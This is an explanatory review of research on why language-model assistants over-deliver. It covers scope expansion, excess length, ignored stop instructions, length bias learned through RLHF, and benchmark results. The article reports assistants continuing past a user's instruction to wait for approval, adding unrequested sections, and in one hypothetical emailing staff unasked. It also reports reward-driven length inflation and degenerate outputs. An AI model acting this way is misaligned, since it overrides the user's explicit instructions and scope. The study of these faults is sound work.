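# Why language models write more than they were asked for: scope and instruction following in multi-part documents

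## What a drafting request asks for, and how a reply can exceed it

Many people use chat assistants built on large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to draft long documents like reports, proposals, manuals and policies. Some ask for the document in stages, so that they can correct the plan before the model builds on it. The assistant often returns the whole document at once, adds parts nobody requested and misses some of the instructions. Researchers study this behaviour under names such as verbosity, overeagerness and instruction violation, which refer to different faults.

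The owner of a small firm might ask a model for a staff handbook in six parts, starting with an outline for approval, then one part at a time at 300 words each. The model sends all six parts at once, 4,000 words in total, with a glossary and a FAQ at the end. If it had followed the request, it would have sent only the outline and waited for approval, and the finished handbook would have been 1,800 words.

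### Four departures from the request

*Scope* is what a request covers: which parts, in what depth, and how far to go before handing back to the user. The glossary and the FAQ are *scope expansion*, which means adding parts, features or actions that the request neither stated nor needed. The reply also has *excess length*, which is text beyond what is sufficient for the request, whether or not it adds new content. The owner gave a *stop instruction*, which tells the model to end after a given stage and wait, but the model kept writing. The limit of 300 words per part was a *constraint*, a checkable condition on the output such as a word limit, a format or required content. The reply broke it, since the six parts would average 550 words even if the glossary and FAQ took up 700 between them.

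These faults tend to occur together, but each can occur alone. Suppose the owner had set no word limit, and the model writes 700 words on leave where 300 would have told staff everything, because it explains the booking procedure twice and then summarises it. The only fault is excess length. If an assistant with access to the firm's email delivers the outline and stops as told, but also emails a copy to the department heads for comment, the only fault is scope expansion, since the reply itself is no longer than it should be. If the model returns the outline and all six parts at once, with each part exactly 300 words and no extras, it has skipped a stop instruction, but the owner did ask for all of the text. A part on leave that arrives on time and on topic but has only 190 words breaks a constraint without being too long.

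The separation is imperfect because, in pure text, an unneeded section nearly always adds excess length too, though a reply can be padded without adding a section. The early delivery also does harm that a word count doesn't measure. If the owner had wanted to merge two parts at the outline stage, all 1,800 words would follow a plan they would have rejected.

Published classifications make some of the same distinctions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorts Reddit users' complaints about AI agents (language models that act through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages) into 23 kinds of failure. It has separate entries for acting on work outside the task, ignoring an explicit instruction and departing from an approved plan. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, also gives separate instructions against over-long written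 documents and widened tasks. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which codes users' inner reactions to replies, combines length, level of detail and breadth in a single category for dissatisfaction with scope. That category can include both a complaint about a padded leave policy and one about an unwanted FAQ, so two studies may use similar labels for different measurements.

Measuring excess length also requires a baseline. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) use a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear for a typical user. If that answer has B characters and the model's reply has L, the excess is max(0, L − B). This works well for simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. The researchers revised or removed any prompt on which reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimum, and reviewers would quickly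 disagree about the minimum for a staff handbook. If the handbook's owner sets a 300-word limit, that limit can serve as the baseline. Otherwise, someone has to judge how much text is enough.

Scope expansion is hard to judge because the addition is sometimes what the user needed. Say the handbook's approved outline has no procedure for reporting harassment, and the model adds one while writing the part on conduct. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember their users' working preferences, has a usable test for this, which counts a step as an addition if removing it would leave the explicit request completely satisfied. The harassment procedure is an addition by that test, though it may also be the most useful page in the handbook. The benchmark treats how much a user wants such extras as a preference, low or high, which seems right, since another owner might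 already have the procedure in a separate policy.

The grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) include a category called necessary collateral, which falls between the requested core and scope expansion. If the conduct part tells staff to "follow the reporting procedure", the procedure itself arguably belongs there. The grader also considers what a reasonable user would expect to find in the result, and distinguishes an agent that proposed an expansion from one that carried it out without saying so.

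Developers' guidance tends to favour proposing extra work before doing it. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told the assistant to notify the user and seek approval where a broader scope would substantially improve the result. (OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026.) Anthropic suggests telling the model to mention a better approach in a sentence and then continue with the task as asked. For the handbook, the model would add one line saying that the outline lacks a harassment procedure and offering to write it. The owner can refuse that offer in a few seconds, which is faster than reading a finished section and then refusing it.

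### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 4,000-word reply takes several thousand of these steps, and developers usually bill by the token.

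A *turn* is one message from the user or one reply from the model. At each new turn, the software usually gives the model the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. When the owner answers the 4,000 words with "please, just the outline", the model's next input includes both those 4,000 words and the complaint. Anthropic describes a small case of the same mechanism. When Claude Opus 5's separate reasoning step is switched off, the model occasionally writes a tool command into its visible text, and that text stays in the history and affects later turns.

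The reply ends when the model produces an end-of-turn token, which has a probability at each step like any other token. Developers can also cap the reply's length. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that a response that reaches the cap stops there. That would cut the handbook off, perhaps in the middle of the part on pay, without making the model plan a shorter one. Unlike the cap, the owner's "300 words each" reaches the model only as more text in the conversation, and the model has to have learned to act on it.

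Learning to predict text does not by itself teach a model to answer a request or to stop at a sensible point. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives examples from base models, which are trained only to predict text. Asked for a creative solution to an overworked student's problems, one base model continued with another question about the student. Another added a remark about partial credit for good ideas, as though the prompt came from an exam paper. Coding prompts that ended with the mark that closes a code block often got an empty reply, probably because the models treated that mark as the end of a document. The researchers had to remove the marks to get an answer.

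*Post-training* turns such a predictor into an assistant. Developers typically train the model on example conversations, then have people or other models compare replies. They use these comparisons to build a *reward model*, which scores replies, and adjust the assistant to produce replies that score well. This process shapes the tone and content of a reply, and also where the model ends it. If longer replies score higher, a concern that Borisov and colleagues trace through earlier work, the model learns to stop later. The outcome differs between models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a model that sets the length of its reply according to how complex it judges the task to be. A six-part handbook presumably counts as complex, even when the owner wants only a ten-line outline at that turn.

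### Why the model has to infer scope

No request spells out everything. Mittal and colleagues argue that people who delegate a task in ordinary language unavoidably delegate many of the decisions about how to do it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. An *ambiguous request* has more than one reading, so the model cannot determine which task the user means. An *underspecified request* makes the task clear but omits information needed to do it as the user wants.

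"Can you put together a staff handbook?" may mean "plan this" or "do this". A guide from Anthropic gives a similar example from programming. When asked "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted the changes made. The guide offers developers two ready-made instructions, one telling the model to act when the intent is unclear and the other telling it to hold back and give recommendations. Neither default suits every user, and the same user may want different defaults at different times.

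Missing information is harder to spot than ambiguity, which is visible in the wording of a request. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* points out that a model can silently assume a missing value and answer confidently, and that an assumption made at an early turn then affects every later turn. If half the firm works nights and the owner never said so, the model will assume a day shift in the part on hours and carry that assumption into the parts on leave and pay.

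Most experiments on such gaps use tasks with checkable answers. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that complete prompts beat underspecified ones by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points across mathematics, medical questions and coding, and concludes that the missing information has to come from the user. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) sampled ten programs for each underspecified coding task. The ten programs were indistinguishable in behavior for 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, so repeating a request often doesn't reveal that it has another reading.

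*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tested agents that search for sources and answer research questions, is the closest of these studies to document drafting. Removing scope constraints from a query substantially lowered most agents' scores for covering what the user needed, while removing the user's preferences generally did less damage. These studies show that models guess, often without any sign of it, but none measured whether the guesses lead to surplus text.

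Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) also says that the model acts on its best guess of what the user wants wherever the user left something undecided, and that larger jobs contain more of these points. The owner's approval step helps because an outline exposes some of these guesses while they are still easy to correct.

Developers want models that can fill gaps. OpenAI's 2025 text told the assistant to consider plausible unstated goals and avoid trivial questions, but to pursue goals only in ways the instructions state or logically dictate. The announcement of its replacement, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand what people intend. Both positions are reasonable, but a model that leans slightly too far towards anticipating needs will add material nobody requested,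 such as glossaries.

However, underspecification excuses only part of the handbook reply. The glossary may have been an honest misjudgement of what new staff would want, but the request was clear about whether to wait for approval and how long each part should be. Under the grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, "fix the build" grants more latitude than "fix this test", and the owner's request was much closer to "fix this test".

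### Delivering too little

A reply can also fail in the opposite way, by omitting requested parts, falling well short of a requested length, or stopping before the work is done. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found such under-delivery in every condition of an experiment with multi-part prompts. Asked for 1,000 words, GPT-4o wrote about 326 and a DeepSeek model about 130, and whole sections were missing. Both wrote far more when the prompt pressed for detail. The experiment used only runs in which the software always picked the most probable next token, and the models are now old. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 completes full coding tasks instead of leaving placeholders. Still, the result is a reason not to treat long-windedness as a fixed property of language models.

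Users also object when a model does too little. *DRACULA* (2026) grouped people's reasons for rejecting actions that a research agent might take on their behalf. In 394 cases the action would have narrowed the work or excluded material they wanted, and in 257 it went beyond what they needed. These counts depend on which actions the system proposed, so they don't show that people prefer breadth. But they do show that a model could cut material users don't need and still annoy many of them by leaving out what they want.

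Length scores can hide missing content. Under the formula that Borisov and colleagues use, a reply shorter than the minimal answer scores zero excess, the same as a reply of exactly the right length, so a one-paragraph handbook would pass. A reply can also be both excessive and incomplete, as when a 4,000-word reply includes an unrequested FAQ but omits the notice period that the owner asked for.

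### Kinds of evidence

Training experiments change the data or the reward and compare the resulting models, so they can identify causes, but these may not be the causes in a commercial assistant whose training is secret. Tests of single replies can count words and broken constraints precisely, but they don't cover later turns. Simulated conversations do, but with an artificial user. Tests of agents are closest to the owner's "wait for my approval" because they record whether the model went on without permission. However, many of them involve code, where an unrequested change may break something, unlike an unrequested FAQ.

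Trials directly test remedies such as staged prompting (the user splits the task into successive requests) and clarifying questions (the model asks them before starting work). They show whether a remedy improved the result for the tasks and models tested. User reports show which faults people run into outside the laboratory, but people post about what annoyed them, so the number of posts is a poor guide to how often a fault occurs. Estimates of the money and time taken up by surplus tokens are only as accurate as their assumptions about how much of the text was surplus.

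## How training rewards longer and more complete replies

The usual explanation traces over-long replies to post-training in four steps. People and LLM judges (language models that grade other models' output) prefer the longer of two replies of similar quality. Reward models learn from those preferences and score longer replies higher. An assistant trained against those scores writes longer replies in chat. Finally, the assistant carries that habit over to drafting documents. Researchers have tested the first three steps many times, and the results have changed since 2023. Hardly anyone has tested the fourth, so it is the weakest part of the argument.

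### Preferences for longer replies

A common way to model a rater's choice between replies A and B is

probability that A wins = sigmoid(quality difference + b × length difference)

where both differences are A minus B, b is the weight the rater gives to length, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. If b is zero, only quality counts. Take two equally good drafts of a leave policy, one of them 300 words longer, and let b be 0.002 per word. The sum in the brackets is 0.6, and the longer draft wins about 65% of the time. The shorter draft would have to be better by 0.6 on the quality scale just to draw level.

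That value of b is only an illustration. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses the same linear form to separate quality from length when training a reward model. The linear form can't hold for very large differences in length, since a reply with 3,000 extra words would then win 99.8% of comparisons, regardless of the quality of those words.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 prefers longer text in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. They used three tasks fairly close to document drafting: a travel blog post, an email to a professor and a blog post comparing smartphones. They generated 100 answers to each with a small open model and had GPT-4 judge pairs of them, twice per pair with the order swapped. When the word counts differed greatly, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer text. This doesn't prove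 a bias, because the longer blog posts may have been better.

The researchers therefore used conversations that people had already compared, and measured how often GPT-4's choice differed from the human one. Its error rate was 0.328 higher when the human had preferred the shorter reply than when the human had preferred the longer one. For GPT-3.5 the gap was 0.428. The human raters also favored longer replies, but less strongly. Some of the gap may come from careless human ratings, since GPT-4 would count as biased whenever it correctly chose a longer reply that the rater had rejected.

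A judge with this preference distorts any ranking that relies on it. The benchmark AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be either concise or as detailed as possible, then compared these replies with its ordinary ones. The concise replies won 22.9% of comparisons, and the detailed replies won 64.3%.

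To correct for this, they fitted a formula like the one above to the judge's decisions, but added a term for the difficulty of each instruction and made the effect of length level off as the difference in length grows. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how the judge would have chosen between replies of equal length. The range for the baseline model then shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of anonymous replies, from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but if it is real, length affected GPT-4 Turbo's choices more than those of the site's users.

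Newer judge models differ in whether they favour longer replies. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge would call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter reply at −0.12. With 50 pairs, Claude's score is a margin of only six verdicts, so it may not reflect a real preference for brevity.

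Formatting mattered at least as much to most of these judges. When the content was identical, four of the five clearly preferred a reply with headings and lists to one in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. A reward based on such judges could favour text that looks like a finished document.

Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter reply was a truncated copy of the longer one, and every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. That is the right choice for most requests. In staged drafting, however, a judge that overlooks the instruction to stop after the outline may mistake the outline for a truncated handbook. The test included no pairs of this kind.

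### What reward models learn from these preferences

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the classic study of the whole process, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when post-training uses a reward model. The researchers trained Llama-7B, a small open model, on three sets of comparisons.

| Comparisons and who or what made them | How often the longer reply won | Average reply before and after training | Share of the reward gain due to length |
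|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human raters | 55.7% | 100 → 230 tokens | 98% |
| Stack, upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 203 → 257 tokens | 47% |
| RLCD, automatic labels | 63.1% | 59 → 94 tokens | 73% |

The researchers calculated the last column by comparing replies of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, the reward hardly rose among replies of similar length, so nearly all of the gain came from longer replies. The Stack replies were already near the length limit before training, which probably explains their lower figure.

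Human raters in the WebGPT data slightly preferred longer replies, and the reward model trained on their choices favored length more strongly. Its scores for replies to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length, but they matched the raters' preferences only 61.5% of the time. The model learned little from most comparisons, and the ones it learned to predict confidently were mostly those where raters had chosen the longer reply. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation but left the model's accuracy barely above chance.

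The researchers then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded replies only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the reward model. On the other two datasets, the length rule did slightly better than the reward model. The judges were language models, which may favor longer replies. But on WebGPT, replies from the model trained with the length rule averaged only 118 tokens, about half as long as those from normal training, so the judges' possible bias can't fully explain the results.

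Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from reward models, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer stretched to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or verbose. An older model did better when the correct answer was verbose, but several newer, leading models did so much worse that a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. We can therefore no longer assume that a reward model favours length, at least in mathematics.

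### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

Even a mild preference can have a large effect once an assistant trains against it. In theory, the fully trained model produces each reply with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Return to the two equally good leave policies, and suppose that the reward model has learned the 0.6 advantage for the longer one exactly. If the starting model was equally likely to write either and β is 0.1, training makes the longer draft e^6, or about 400, times as likely as the shorter one. The raters had preferred it by less than two to one. This is a theoretical end point that an actual training run need not reach.

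*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a fairly recent open model. The reward model was one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, and its developers had curated its training data to remove a preference for verbose replies. The average reply on a chat benchmark still doubled, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

A second run multiplied each reward by 1/(1 + α × length/average length), where the average is over the replies the model had just produced for the same prompt. If α is 0.33, a reply of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. Replies averaged 1,178 tokens, about a thousand fewer than in the first run, and the benchmark score was slightly higher, at 92.8 against 90.6, so the extra length had apparently not helped. Since both runs used the same starting model, prompts and reward model,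 this is good evidence that the reward caused the growth in length.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for why a reward model with curated data still made replies longer. Developers usually check a reward model on a fixed collection of replies, but during training the assistant starts to write replies unlike any in that collection, and the check is a poor guide to how the reward model will score those. The researchers re-tested one published correction for length bias. Over a whole benchmark, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among replies to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter replies, and in three of them the link between reward and length was stronger than before the correction.

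*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, states that checks and corrections made before training often failed to prevent length bias once training began. The company therefore monitored reply length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the assistant began to gain reward by writing more.

Penalizing every token is simpler, but it can make the content worse. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a three-billion-parameter model. At the highest penalty, replies averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without one. The model also stated its answers with more confidence, while its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score unhedged replies as confident.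 In a handbook, the model could write a shorter section on notice periods but state the wrong period without qualification.

### From chat replies to drafts

Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer blog posts and emails, which is the best support for the idea that the reward for length carries over to drafting. But their finding covers a judge's preferences on three pieces of writing and doesn't show what an assistant learns from such a judge. The training experiments by Singhal and colleagues and Li and colleagues used questions, conversations and general chat prompts. Neither team asked for a document in stages or counted sections that the user hadn't requested.

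A preference for length also explains some faults better than others. It would account for the padded part on leave, and it could account for an unrequested glossary, since adding a section is an easy way to add words. But something else has to explain why the assistant continues past the outline without waiting for approval, because it could have lengthened the outline itself by adding notes under every heading.

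Long replies may also have other causes. Borisov and colleagues point to findings that models sometimes add text when they are uncertain. A model uncertain whether half the firm works nights might cover both cases, even if training had never rewarded length.

### Why waiting for the user earns no credit

Another pressure comes from scoring each reply on its own. In standard RLHF, the training software picks a prompt, the assistant writes one reply, and the reward model scores the completed reply. What the user does next doesn't affect the score.

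Suppose the handbook outline alone would score 5 and the complete handbook 7. If the assistant stopped at the outline, the owner could correct the plan and, a few turns later, have a handbook that would score 9. Training on single replies favours sending the complete handbook at once, because it scores higher than the outline. The 9 isn't counted because it depends on later turns.

Stopping after the outline can still earn a high score if the scorer gives enough credit for obeying the instruction to wait. A careful rater would give that credit and might score the outline an 8, but a reward model that has mostly learned to value detail might not. Including earlier turns in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the score still covers only the newest reply. Some methods, such as CollabLLM, instead reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation.

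This argument follows from how the reward works and seems sound, but its practical effect is less clear. Singhal and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Lamparth and colleagues varied how they treated length in their experiments, but didn't compare assistants trained with and without credit for later turns.

### A reward that made replies shorter

If some rewards can lengthen replies, others should be able to shorten them. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, saw this happen when they trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of tasks. The first, IFTrain, already existed and rewards only constraints a program can check, such as formats and required words. A reply that meets all of them scores 1, and any other scores close to zero. The program never checks whether the reply answers the question.

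The researchers built the second set, LIFT-Train, from requests to draft a document on a given topic, most of which include an outline. For tasks with an outline, a tenth of the reward depends on following it, and the rest depends on meeting constraints within the sections. Many of these constraints concern content, such as explaining the origins of a tournament, and an LLM judge checks whether the section meets them. A reply with perfect formatting but no real content therefore gets very little reward.

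The median reply length under IFTrain fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. The reward had reached its maximum by step 180. Some replies consisted of little more than the required words, and later ones included empty section headings or a single phrase repeated many times. At step 390, 38% of replies scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. No reply did so under LIFT-Train, where the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words.

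The collapse makes sense because IFTrain didn't reward answering the question, and an extra sentence could break a constraint. In Singhal and colleagues' work, by contrast, the reward model scored longer replies higher, and the model's replies grew longer.

Comparing IFTrain with LIFT-Train isolates the effect of the reward less well than comparing the two runs by Li and colleagues, because the tasks changed along with the reward. The tasks in LIFT-Train are to write documents, which are naturally longer than replies to the everyday chat requests in IFTrain, so the gap between 18 and 500 words exaggerates the reward's effect. To make the tasks more similar, Goldstein and colleagues also trained on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, whose prompts look much like IFTrain's. This version also rewarded content, and replies didn't collapse in length, although the topics still differed from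 IFTrain's.

Rewarding content guarded against replies that were too short, but that doesn't mean the replies kept to the request. A median length of 500 words could be exactly what the outlines called for, or it could include 200 words of padding that neither met nor broke any constraint.

These length experiments all used small open models, with between three and eight billion parameters. They show that a reward can change how much a model writes, but not that this is why ChatGPT or Claude sends six parts of a handbook when the owner asked for an outline. The companies don't publish their full reward data, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the rewards give to length, or whether they give any credit for waiting. Commercial assistants also go through several kinds of training and may receive standing instructions about style from the company, any of which could lengthen or shorten a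 reply. The *MiniMax-M1* report confirms that at least one developer ran into length bias while training a full-scale model. The company corrected for it during training, so the finished model may pad its replies less than the small experiments suggest.

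## Tests of how much models write, with and without a length limit

The training of ChatGPT and Claude is secret, but anyone can send them prompts and count the words in their responses. Researchers have done this with trivial questions, where nearly every word of the response is unnecessary, and with requests for long documents, where older models often wrote far too little.

### Questions that need only a few words

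YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues released in January 2026, has 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Sixty are nearly empty messages, such as "fix this", "thanks" or a bare "42", for which a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification is enough. Another 126 are questions about a single fact, and 118 are requests for one line of code or one command. Each prompt comes with a minimal sufficient answer, such as "George Orwell" for "Who wrote 1984?".

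The researchers sent each prompt with no earlier conversation or standing instructions, then counted the excess characters in the visible reply, ignoring formatting marks. For example, the freezing point of water in Celsius can be given in one character, 0, so a 147-character reply that adds the Fahrenheit value and a note about pressure and impurities has an excess of 146. A model's score in each of the three categories is its median excess, which stops a few very long replies from dominating, and its overall score is the average of those medians.

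The results cover 76 entries, some of which are the same model with its reasoning step switched on or off. These seven show the range, in surplus characters:

| Model | Nearly empty prompts | Single facts | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
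| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the briefest model, and few others were brief in every category. GPT-5 added almost nothing when asked for a fact but a good deal when given an empty prompt, while Grok 4.1 Fast did the reverse, so a single habit of writing too much can't explain the scores. Reasoning had no consistent effect. It made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5, tripled Qwen-Plus's excess and halved DeepSeek V3.2's.

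Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation between release date and excess was only 0.21 across the 57 models with known dates. Release date would account for about 4% of the variation, and the trend may well be chance (p ≈ 0.12). Changes between releases from one developer can be much larger. GLM models from the Chinese company Z.AI fell from 1,427 surplus characters in version 4.5 to 66 in version 4.7.

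Many models write more than they need to when a prompt says almost nothing. In 33 of the 76 entries, the median reply to such a prompt had over 200 surplus characters, or about two sentences. Some replies were far longer. Given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, rainbows, baseball and Lewis Carroll before asking whether the user had a question in mind. Given "1", DeepSeek V3.2 wrote in its reasoning that the message was ambiguous and that it could ask for clarification, but that since it was supposed to be helpful, it would assume the user wanted information about the number 1. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the reply, but this example fits the researchers' view that training has made assistants tend to give substantive answers even when there is nothing to answer.

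YapBench is much less informative about drafting, because drafts have no agreed minimum length. A model that adds three sentences to a line of code also won't necessarily add a glossary to a handbook. The first version of the benchmark has no tasks where detail is useful, such as drafting a careful message, but the researchers plan to add some as a control.

### Extra words and uncertainty

One older explanation is that models pad their answers when they are unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) named this behaviour verbosity compensation in the main study of it, which Borisov and colleagues summarise. Models in that study often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise, and GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks. The wordier answers were often less accurate and tended to have higher perplexity, meaning the model had given lower probabilities to the words it produced.

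An unsure model that pads its answers would produce this pattern. But a hard question could also make an answer both long and wrong, without the uncertainty causing the length. Models also write too much about easy questions. In another study that Borisov and colleagues describe, Chiang and Lee (2024) used arithmetic problems that already contained their answers. Models trained with RLHF still wrote out long calculations and often introduced errors.

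The factual questions in YapBench are just as easy, so doubt about the facts is a poor explanation for the 130 characters that Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically added. Doubt about what the user wants could still explain the replies to "42", but YapBench can't test that idea because it didn't measure the models' uncertainty. The figure for GPT-4 also describes a much earlier generation of assistants.

### What a word limit changes

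The obvious remedy for a long reply is to set a limit. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They set a cap of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, or none, and collected five replies for each combination. Their main interest was political emphasis, but they also reported the average length in words:

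| Model | 50-word cap | 200-word cap | 1,000-word cap | No limit | 1,000-word cap relative to no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 190 | 881 | 422 | 2.1 times |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 190 | 732 | 441 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 185 | 504 | 268 | 1.9 times |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 168 | 587 | 382 | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43 | 163 | 571 | 373 | 1.5 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 146 | 612 | 393 | 1.6 times |
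| Gemma 4 31B | 41 | 143 | 442 | 317 | 1.4 times |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 107 | 280 | 181 | 1.5 times |

Every average is below its cap, though individual replies may have gone over, and most models came fairly close to the smaller caps. Surprisingly, all eight models wrote considerably more with a 1,000-word cap than with no cap. A cap of 1,000 should make no difference to a model that writes 422 words without one.

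Models may treat a word cap as a hint about how long a reply the user wants, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to follow that hint more literally than Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged between 88% and 98% of every cap, as if each were a target. Grok 4 wrote 181 words without a limit, 107 with a cap of 200, which it would have met anyway, and only 280 with a cap of 1,000. Inferring the desired length from the cap is often sensible, because someone who wants 300 words has little reason to mention 1,000. The wording probably matters too, as "in 1,000 words" sounds more like a target than "no more than 1,000 words" does. A handbook owner who sets a generous cap as a safeguard may therefore get longer parts than with no cap.

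*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a length limit on a task much closer to drafting a report. Each of twenty models read ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and wrote a planning brief that covered twelve named steps. The prompt set a 3,000-word limit. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words with the limit and 7,084 without it, and none of the 50 briefs it wrote with the limit went over. GPT-5.4 averaged 2,111 words with the limit and 5,898 without it.

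Thirteen of the twenty other models exceeded the limit at least once, and 289 of the 660 briefs (44%) were too long. Claude Opus 5 went over in 27 of its 30 briefs, one of which reached 7,069 words. Gemini 3.8 Flash went over every time and averaged 5,239 words. Different ways of counting words in tables and headings might explain some of the smaller overruns, but not overruns this large. Better models didn't reliably stay within the limit more often. Claude Sonnet 5 never exceeded it, although its briefs scored lower for content than those of Opus 5.

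Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote more with a length limit, averaging 2,090 words with it and fewer than 1,800 without it.

MA-Bench also gives some idea of how much the extra words improved the briefs. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs, and the weighted score is 1 for a brief that meets all of them and makes none of the listed mistakes. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.485 with the limit and 0.562 without it, so its longer briefs weren't just padding. But the additional 4,751 words raised the score only about a thirteenth as much per thousand words as the 2,333 in the limited version. The score doesn't penalise length, so it doesn't show whether the gain justified an extra twenty minutes of reading.

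Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also found diminishing returns from longer replies when they checked replies against a list of the main arguments on each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 42% of the arguments in replies of 150 to 200 words and 57% in replies of 700 to 1,000 words.

### Falling short of long targets

When users asked for very long texts, older models usually wrote less than they were asked for. In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models 360 tasks, including answering questions, summarising and creative writing. Half the tasks were in Chinese. They set each task at ten lengths between 16 and 8,192 words (or characters, for Chinese), using each length once as an exact target, once as a maximum and once as a minimum, for a total of 10,800 requests per model.

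For exact targets, the score depends on the relative error d, which is the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length:

score = 100 × e^(5d) if the text is too short, and 100 × e^(−2d) if it is too long

If the handbook owner asks for exactly 300 words, a part that is 37% too short (190 words) scores 16, slightly lower than the 19 for a part that is 83% too long (550 words). The stated reason is that users can delete surplus text. That is fair for a single answer, but less so for an owner who has to read six parts to find what to delete.

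Only three models averaged 60 or more on exact length targets, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 75.4. Maximums were easier to meet than minimums, with 19 models scoring above 90 on maximums and six on minimums. For exact targets of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40.

The researchers also asked for at least 32,768 words, or roughly the model's maximum output if that was smaller. Only seven models reliably reached the minimum even in the longest tenth of their replies. Most of the others stopped well before the maximum output their developers advertised.

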